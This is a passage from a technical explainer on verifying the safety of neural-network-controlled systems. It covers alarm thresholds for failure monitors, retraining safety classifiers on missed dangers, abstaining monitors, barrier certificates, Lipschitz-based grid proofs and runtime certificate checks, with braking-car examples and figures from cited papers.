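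Automatic intervention can also cause accidents. If one unnecessary emergency stop in 200 leads to a rear-end collision as bad as the crash it was meant to prevent, a miss is only 200 times as harmful as a false alarm. The threshold then rises from 0.001 to about 0.005.

*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) shows how the best alarm threshold depends on the response to an alarm. The paper tests a monitor that watches software agents and predicts when they will fail. One threshold produced no false alarms but caught only 11.3% of failures, which suits automatic resets. Another caught 85.2% of failures, with 86.4% of its alarms correct, which suits alerts to a person. But most of the runs failed, so alarms on randomly chosen runs would also usually have been correct. On the same data, the paper reports a lift of 1.02 for the monitor, meaning that its alarms were correct only 1.02 times as often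 as random ones would be.

The value of a correct alarm depends on its timing and on the fallback it triggers. *RESCUE* (2026) examines monitors for robots whose networks turn camera images and instructions into movements. One monitor had a false-alarm rate of only 2.3%, but the estimated drawbacks of acting on its alarms still outweighed the benefits. In one setting, each monitor raised its alarm after the point of no return in more than half of the episodes where the researchers could compare the two times. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) analysed 30 failed driving missions and found that the fallback had started in all of them but was not enough. Because all 30 missions failed, they can't be used to estimate how often the fallback works, but they show that a mission can fail even after a correct alarm.

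A threshold can also stop working as intended after deployment. In *RESCUE*, a monitor tuned to a false-alarm rate of 5% had an actual rate of 26.5%. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) updates the threshold during operation. When the monitor updated its threshold using only successful episodes, it had a false-alarm rate of 8.2% on one set of tasks and flagged 94% of failures. When it used every episode, the false-alarm rate fell to 0.5%, but it flagged only 29% of failures. Even the version that used only successful episodes had false-alarm rates of 19% to 37% when several kinds of change occurred together.

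False alarms do the least harm when the classifier is used to choose what to test next, since each one wastes only one run. If finding a failure is worth as much as 500 runs, any state with at least a 1 in 500 chance of failing is worth testing. The analyst can rank the states by score and test them from the highest down until the budget runs out, so only the order of the scores matters. But the analyst would then never test a dangerous region with low scores, so some runs should start from states that the classifier labels safe.

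### Lowering the threshold

Phan and colleagues tried two ways of making their classifiers more cautious. The simpler one, *threshold selection*, lowers the threshold from 0.5 without retraining. The table gives the results per 10,000 test states, with the added false alarms calculated from the changes in accuracy that they report.

| System | New threshold | Missed dangers | False alarms added |
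|---|---|---|---|
| Nerve cell | 0.32 | 10 → 5 | 7 |
| Nerve cell | 0.06 | 10 → 0 | 47 |
| Quadcopter | 0.28 | 4 → 1 | 5 |
| Quadcopter | 0.16 | 4 → 0 | 16 |
| Helicopter | 0.33 | 3 → 2 | 0 |
| Powertrain | 0.34 | 33 → 21 | 22 |

Removing the first few misses adds fewer false alarms than removing the last ones. For the nerve cell, removing the first five misses added 7 false alarms, while removing the other five added 40. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, even the second step is well worth taking.

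A classifier that misses no dangerous states in a test may still miss some outside it. For a classifier with no misses among 10,000 test states, Phan and colleagues give a 99% confidence interval for the miss rate that extends up to 0.06% of all states.

Lowering the threshold works best on dangers near the border, where scores are intermediate. If all the training states around the car's pocket are safe, the classifier may give the pocket the same near-zero score as the safe region. Any threshold low enough to flag the pocket would then flag much of that region too.

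### Retraining on missed dangers

The second method, *falsification-guided adaptation*, searches for missed dangers and adds them to the training data:

1. Search for states where the classifier's score is as far as possible from the true label. Phan and colleagues use a *genetic algorithm*, which repeatedly combines and alters its best candidates.
2. Keep the missed dangers and discard the false alarms.
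3. Retrain the classifier with the missed dangers added.
4. Repeat until the search finds no more.

The search uses the classifier's scores and needs the true label of each candidate. If the system is deterministic, running it provides that label, so the search doesn't require the system's equations. Unlike threshold selection, the search can find a dangerous region where the classifier's scores are low and change the classifier there.

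At first, the search found hundreds or thousands of misses per round on the nerve cell, the quadcopter and the helicopter. After 5 to 10 rounds it found none. The measured false-negative rate had fallen to zero, and false alarms had risen slightly.

The powertrain was much harder. The search kept finding about 70 misses per round, and after 150 rounds the false-negative rate had fallen only from 0.33% to 0.15% of all test states. False alarms rose from 0.48% to 2.89%, so the total number of errors nearly quadrupled. Per 10,000 states, retraining removed 18 misses and added 241 false alarms. Lowering the threshold removed two-thirds as many misses (12) but added less than a tenth as many false alarms (22).

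### What the convergence theorem assumes

Phan and colleagues also prove that repeated retraining eventually leaves no missed dangers, with a probability as close to 1 as desired. The proof assumes that after each round the classifier correctly labels every positive training state, and that its false-positive rate is no higher on the training states than on new ones. It also assumes that the search always finds a missed danger if one exists.

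Meeting the second assumption is at least as hard as verifying the system. If a classifier calls every state safe, its missed dangers are exactly the system's positive states. A search that always finds a miss if one exists would therefore find a positive state in any unsafe system, and finding none would prove the system safe. Such a search could verify the system directly, without a trained classifier. The argument about two cars with identical executions shows that no search limited to finitely many runs can do this for a black box with more starting states than anyone can run.

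The genetic algorithm has no such guarantee. It found no more misses on three of the systems, which was evidence that misses had become rare or hard to find. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions may be difficult to guarantee in practice.

The proof also relies on a bound from statistical learning theory that applies to independent training states drawn from the same distribution as the test states, but the search is designed to pick states that the classifier gets wrong. The bound covers only the probability of a miss, which can be zero even when some missed dangers remain. The theorem sets no limit on false alarms, so a classifier that ended up calling every state unsafe would satisfy it.

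### Letting the classifier abstain

The methods so far give a verdict for every state. A classifier can instead *abstain* when it is likely to be wrong, and leave the decision to a slower check or a safe fallback. Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti (2021), in *Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability*, built a monitor that abstains in this way for systems observed only through noisy and incomplete measurements.

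The monitor compares each prediction with several thousand calibration examples. Suppose the network gives "safe" a score of 0.6 and "unsafe" a score of 0.4. The network gave the true label a score of 0.6 or less in 3% of the calibration examples, and 0.4 or less in 1%. The prediction's *credibility* is then 0.03, which is low because the network gave the true label a higher score in the other 97% of examples. Its *confidence* is 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, which is high because the alternative label, "unsafe", fits poorly. A second, simpler classifier learns which combinations of credibility and confidence tend to accompany mistakes, and the monitor rejects predictions with those combinations.

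In this version, one network reconstructs the system's recent states from the measurements and another classifies them. The table shows how well this worked on five of the six systems tested, with 10,000 test cases for each.

| System | Missed dangers detected | False alarms detected | Predictions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 81 of 91 | 63 of 66 | 10.0% |
| Coupled oscillators | 17 of 17 | 15 of 15 | 3.5% |
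| Water tanks | 52 of 56 | 51 of 51 | 10.5% |
| Enzyme model | 52 of 52 | 24 of 24 | 6.1% |
| Helicopter | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 4.0% |

The monitor detected 210 of the 224 missed dangers. But about eight in nine of the predictions it rejected were correct, because errors are rare. Cairoli and colleagues then labelled some of the uncertain cases and retrained the monitor on them, which reduced the average rejection rate from about 9% to 6%. Detection did not improve everywhere, and on the water tanks the retrained monitor still failed to detect 5 of 49 missed dangers.

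Whether abstaining is worthwhile depends on what happens next. If a false alarm carries a loss of 1, a miss 1,000 and a conclusive extra check 0.2, abstaining to run the check gives the lowest expected loss when the probability of danger is between 0.0002 and 0.8. If abstaining triggers the same emergency stop as an alarm, it carries the same loss as an alarm and offers no advantage over lowering the alarm threshold.

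Abstention also depends on the network being less certain where it is wrong. This is often true near the border between safe and dangerous states, where most errors occur. But if the network gives the car's pocket the same high "safe" score as the safe states around it, the pocket's confidence and credibility will match theirs, and the monitor will accept the prediction.

Only a threshold of zero rules out missed dangers for every possible system, and at that threshold the classifier calls every state unsafe. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) makes the same point about a monitor so strict that every input triggers a warning, which is safe but performs badly. At any higher threshold, a dangerous state can score too low to trigger an alarm, and finitely many executions cannot rule this out. Weighting missed dangers more heavily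 can make them rarer while increasing false alarms, but it cannot make the classifier's "safe" verdicts sound.

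## What extra knowledge turns a learned verdict into a proof?

To prove that a learned "safe" verdict is correct, an analyst needs information that also applies to starting states from which nobody has run the system. The plant's equations and the controller's weights together provide the most. A guaranteed limit on how quickly the outcome can change as the starting state changes provides less, but it can be enough, and so can some knowledge of the system's structure.

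### Barrier certificates

With the full equations, a learning algorithm can guess an argument for safety and a sound tool can check it. The guess is often a *barrier certificate*, a function *B* that assigns a number to every state and meets three conditions:

1. *B* is zero or negative at every starting state.
2. *B* is positive at every unsafe state.
3. No execution can take *B* from zero or below to above zero.

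To get from a starting state to an unsafe one, an execution would have to make the crossing that the third condition rules out. The conditions involve no time bound, so the proof covers executions of any length.

Suppose the braking car has a grip of 0.7 and starts 18 to 20 metres from the obstacle at no more than 14 m/s. The two-neuron controller now adjusts its command continuously. A candidate certificate is

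*B*(*d*, *v*) = *v*² − 12·*d* + 12.

At the starting states, *B* is at most 14² − 12·18 + 12 = −8. At the obstacle, *d* is 0 and *B* is at least 12. For the third condition, the distance shrinks at rate *v* and the speed falls at rate *a*, so *B* changes at rate 12·*v* − 2·*a*·*v*. The network verifier has proved that the brake command is at least 0.92 within 20 metres, which makes *a* at least 6.31. *B* therefore falls at a rate of at least 0.62·*v* while the car is moving and stays constant once it stops, so the car never reaches the obstacle.

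The proof does not depend on where the formula came from. If the guess had used 13 in place of both 12s, the check would have failed, because *B* could then rise when the car brakes at 0.92. The car would be just as safe, so a candidate's failure does not show whether the system is safe.

### Fitting a certificate and checking it

Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues (2018), in *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems*, were among the first to find barrier certificates for plants with neural network controllers. Their procedure alternates between fitting and checking:

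1. Simulate the closed loop from random states.
2. Use a linear program to find a quadratic function *W* that is positive and falls along all the simulated runs.
3. Use the solver dReal to search the region between the starting set and the unsafe set for a state where *W* does not fall. If dReal finds one, simulate from it, add the new run to the linear program and repeat step 2.
4. If dReal proves that no such state exists, choose a level *ℓ* that separates the starting states from the unsafe ones, and confirm the separation with dReal. The barrier certificate is *W* − *ℓ*.

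Inaccurate simulations don't invalidate the proof, because they only supply a candidate *W*. But the proof requires the equations and weights in dReal to match those of the deployed system, which Tuncali and colleagues state as an assumption.

Tuncali and colleagues tested the procedure on a car that steers along a straight line at constant speed. Its two state variables are its distance from the line and its heading error. The controllers had between 10 and 1,000 neurons, and one to three rounds of fitting were enough on average. The average total time was 153 seconds with 1,000 neurons but 746 seconds with 300, so dReal's running time depended on more than the network's size. They caution that they had not yet tried the procedure on real-world designs. The procedure ends without a verdict if the linear program has no solution or the rounds run out.

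A certificate can also be a neural network, which can form more complicated boundaries than a quadratic function. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026) build the check into the training of such a network in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*. At every training step, their method computes guaranteed bounds on *B* over the whole starting set and the whole unsafe set. It also splits the state space into pieces, discards those where *B* provably cannot be zero, and bounds how fast *B* can change in the rest. The training loss adds up the worst violations these bounds allow. A loss of zero therefore proves that all three conditions hold, whereas an ordinary classifier with zero training loss has only matched its training labels.

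Set-based training found a certificate in all ten attempts on each of 13 benchmarks with two to nine state variables, and its average time per benchmark ranged from 0.5 to 19 seconds. FOSSIL, an established tool that alternates between training and verification, succeeded in every attempt on ten of the benchmarks and in 70% to 90% of attempts on the other three. Set-based training was faster than FOSSIL on nine benchmarks and slower on four. On the slowest of those four, it took 19 seconds and FOSSIL took 0.1 seconds.

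Kranzlmüller and colleagues chose the network and the splitting scheme separately for each benchmark. With other choices, the success rate on one four-variable system fell as low as 30%. None of the 13 systems has a neural network controller, so the results do not show how well the method works on systems that do.

### Covering a set with a grid of runs

An analyst without the equations can still obtain a proof from a valid Lipschitz constant. Let *g*(*x*) be the safety margin of the run from state *x*. For the braking car, this is the distance left when it stops, with a crash counting as zero. Suppose *g* changes by at most *L* per unit of distance between starting states, and every starting state is within a radius *r* of one that the analyst has run. The whole set is safe if

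*g*(*xᵢ*) > *L*·*r* for every tested state *xᵢ*.

The margin at an untested state is at most *L*·*r* lower than at its nearest tested state, so it is still above zero.

For example, suppose starting speeds range from 10 to 18 m/s and grips from 0.6 to 0.9. The analyst knows that the distance left changes by at most 5 metres per 1 m/s of speed and 80 metres per unit of grip. The analyst divides this rectangle of starts into cells 1 m/s wide and 0.05 of grip high, and runs the car once from the centre of each, which takes 48 runs. Every start is within 0.5 m/s and 0.025 of grip of a centre, so its distance left differs from that run's by at most 5·0.5 + 80·0.025 = 4.5 metres. If all 48 runs end with more than 4.5 metres left, every start in the rectangle is safe.

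If one run ends with only 3 metres left, the cell it started from remains unproved. The analyst can divide that cell into four smaller ones and run the car from the centre of each, where having 2.25 metres left is enough. Like an over-approximating tool, this method may fail to prove that a safe cell is safe, but it won't pass an unsafe one.

*Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that apply the same rule to barrier certificates. The analyst starts the system at each point of a grid, records its state one step later and fits a certificate *B* to these pairs. If *B* meets its conditions at the grid points with a margin of at least the Lipschitz constant times the grid radius, it meets them everywhere. Each run lasts only one step, so neighbouring runs have little time to separate, but the grid has to cover the whole state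 space instead of just the starting states.

Random samples can replace the grid. The conclusion then covers every state, but it holds only at a chosen confidence level, because the samples might leave a large gap. Samari and colleagues consider both versions suited mainly to simulators, since a physical system is hard to restart from thousands of chosen states.

### When the constant comes from data

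A Lipschitz constant estimated from the runs cannot replace a known one, because the steepest change seen in the runs is only a lower bound on the true constant. If all 48 runs missed the car's pocket, the estimate could be 3 metres per 1 m/s when the true figure is at least 400.

*DryVR*, a verification tool that Fan, Qi and colleagues presented in 2017, makes a learned limit of this kind the centre of the method. It is designed for systems whose rules for switching between modes are known but whose motion within each mode is a black box. From simulated runs, DryVR learns a *discrepancy function*, which bounds how far apart two executions can be at time *t*. A typical form is

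distance at time *t* ≤ *K*·e^(*γt*)·(distance at the start),

where *K* and *γ* are the learned numbers. If *K* is 1 and *γ* is 0.1 per second, every execution that starts within 0.5 metres of a simulated one stays within 0.83 metres of it for five seconds. DryVR surrounds each simulated run with a tube of this kind, covers the starting set with such tubes and checks whether any of them touches the unsafe set. When a tube does, it can simulate more runs and use narrower tubes.

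A "safe" result from DryVR is a proof if the discrepancy function is valid for every pair of executions. But DryVR guarantees only that, with high confidence, the learned function's bound fails for at most a small fraction of the sampling distribution. The two executions on either side of the pocket's edge could be in that fraction, so the data support the bound but do not prove it.

*Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, from late 2025, also learns from data but requires an assumption about smoothness. It uses an *autoencoder*, a pair of networks that compress a state into a few numbers and reconstruct it. Several states can share one compressed point, so the method predicts a set of possible next points, using a Gaussian process with a bound on its error. It then divides the compressed space into cells and records which cells each one might lead to. It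 verifies a cell only if every path from it reaches the goal without touching an unsafe cell.

In the largest test, a network steered a robot using 24 laser range readings. The encoder compressed these readings and the robot's position, 26 variables in all, to two. The method verified about 48% of the compressed space in roughly two hours. The rest was not necessarily dangerous. In a test with six variables, about 60% of the runs that started in cells marked as failing reached the goal safely.

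The guarantee assumes that the system moves in discrete steps without noise, that every state variable is measurable, and that the analyst knows which states the system can reach in one step from the region of interest. The error bound also requires a limit on how irregular the dynamics can be, which the analyst can derive from a Lipschitz constant. Under the paper's method, the analyst may estimate this constant by sampling. The paper's stated confidence of at least 99.99% comes from the step that maps regions into the compressed space, so it does not cover the risk that the sampled estimate is too low.

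### Knowing the system's structure

Sometimes the analyst knows what kind of equations govern a system but not the numbers in them. Samari and colleagues explain that one noise-free recording can then completely determine the behaviour of a linear plant with *n* state variables and *m* inputs. The recording needs at least *n* + *m* steps, and the inputs must vary enough that the measurements are not redundant. Similar methods work for some nonlinear plants if the analyst has a list that includes every term in the equations, such as grip times brake command, and only the coefficients are unknown. These methods cover only the plant, so for a network-controlled system the analyst also needs the network's weights or a reliable bound on its commands.

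Another useful property is *monotonicity*, which means that executions keep the order in which they start. If the analyst knows that starting faster never leaves the car more room and that a grippier road never leaves it less room, a single safe run from 18 m/s at a grip of 0.6 would prove the whole rectangle safe, replacing the 48 runs. Physics makes this order plausible for a car with a fixed brake command. But a network can violate this order by braking hard at 18 m/s and too late at 15 m/s, and the pocket is such a violation.

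### Checking a certificate during operation

Verifying a certificate over the whole state space can take too long, but a single run visits only a tiny part of that space. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) illustrates the difference with grids. With 10 grid points along each variable, covering a six-variable space takes a million points, while covering one path through it takes about 10.

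The monitor treats the controller as a black box but knows the plant's equations and the limits on the control inputs. At every step, it computes all the states the system could reach within a chosen time under any permitted input. The system continues unless this set touches the unsafe set, in which case the monitor checks the nearby part of the certificate's boundary and triggers a fallback if the check fails. Because the certificate is a ReLU network, the monitor only has to check linear inequalities for each piece of the boundary.

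Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated satellite approaching another, with six state variables and a new command every 0.1 seconds. The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average when looking up to 20 seconds ahead. During operation, it found violations of one certificate on which an offline verifier had reached no verdict within two hours. The verifier found another certificate invalid. The monitor found a violation of that certificate in 5 of 323 runs when it looked 4 seconds ahead and in 181 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. An invalid certificate can therefore still hold along many individual runs.

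The proof covers only the near future of the current run, and the check has to finish before the next observation. Henzinger and colleagues note that near the certificate's boundary there may be many pieces to check, and the fallback may start too late to prevent a failure.

### Repairing a certificate after a change

A valid certificate can become useless when the surroundings change. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case where a new obstacle appears after deployment. The method changes the certificate only inside a box around the obstacle, and there it changes only the last layer of the certificate network. The network's output is linear in that layer's weights, so the barrier conditions at a grid of points form a linear program. Margins based on Lipschitz constants extend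 the conditions to the states between those points, as in the braking example.

If the linear program has no solution, the method also adjusts the controller inside the box, and if that fails, it retrains both the controller and the certificate there. It then has to check every possible entry to and exit from the box, because two certificates that are each valid in their own region may be incompatible at the border.

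Lv and colleagues added five obstacles in turn to each of four simulated systems, and their local repair method restored a valid certificate every time. Retraining from scratch succeeded on only three of the systems, and only for the first obstacle. In those cases, local repair was 3.5 to 26 times faster (17.3 times on average). The first repair on a pendulum took more than 15 minutes because it required local retraining, while the next two took about a minute and a half each. After five obstacles, the controllers' average reward had fallen by 16.2%.

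Box size also mattered. On two of the systems, a box at 60% of the default size was too small for a repair to succeed, and one at 140% required local retraining. All of this relies on knowing the plant's dynamics and valid Lipschitz constants, and on detecting the obstacle.

### Verifying the classifier is a different proof

A safety classifier is often a small neural network, so a network verifier can prove facts about it quickly. However, a proof about the classifier does not prove that the system is safe. Suppose a classifier trained on 20,000 runs of the braking car missed the pocket. A verifier could correctly prove that the classifier's score is below 0.5 for every speed and grip in a box that contains the pocket, even though the car crashes when it starts there.

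The verifier has proved that the classifier labels the whole box safe. To conclude that the box is safe, the analyst would also have to prove that those labels match the execution outcomes, which is the original verification problem. Adding neurons to the classifier or using a complete verifier instead of an incomplete one does not help, because the calculation does not include the plant.

A proof about the controller alone is likewise not enough to prove a property of the closed loop. Tuncali and colleagues note that it can contribute to such a proof if the analyst also has a suitable model of the network's surroundings, but that these models are hard to obtain.

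A proof about a classifier can still help by showing that a region labelled safe contains no isolated "unsafe" labels that sampling missed. This makes the region a well-defined candidate for a check against the plant. The classifier's boundary can also serve as a candidate barrier certificate, which a sound tool can test by checking whether any execution crosses it from states labelled safe to states labelled unsafe.

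### Letting the classifier propose and a sound tool decide

When the equations and weights are available, an analyst can use the classifier to decide where to run the verifier. For the braking car, the classifier would quickly identify the large region where a crash is unavoidable and trying to prove safety would waste time. The analyst then runs the verifier, an over-approximating tool, on the regions labelled safe, and only its proofs count as "safe" verdicts.

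The classifier's mistakes now affect how much computation the analysis needs and how much it covers, but not its soundness. A false alarm may lead the analyst to leave a safe region unproved, and if the classifier misses a danger, the tool cannot prove that the region containing it is safe.

Suppose the classifier labels every start below 18 m/s safe, but the pocket lies in that strip. The analyst divides the strip into 96 pieces, each 1 m/s wide and 0.05 of grip high. If the tool's bounds are tight enough, the tool proves 95 pieces safe and returns "unknown" for the one that contains the pocket. The pocket fills 2% of that piece, so about 230 random runs from it have a 99% chance of including a crash. Sampling from the whole rectangle would take about 55,000 runs to reach the same chance.
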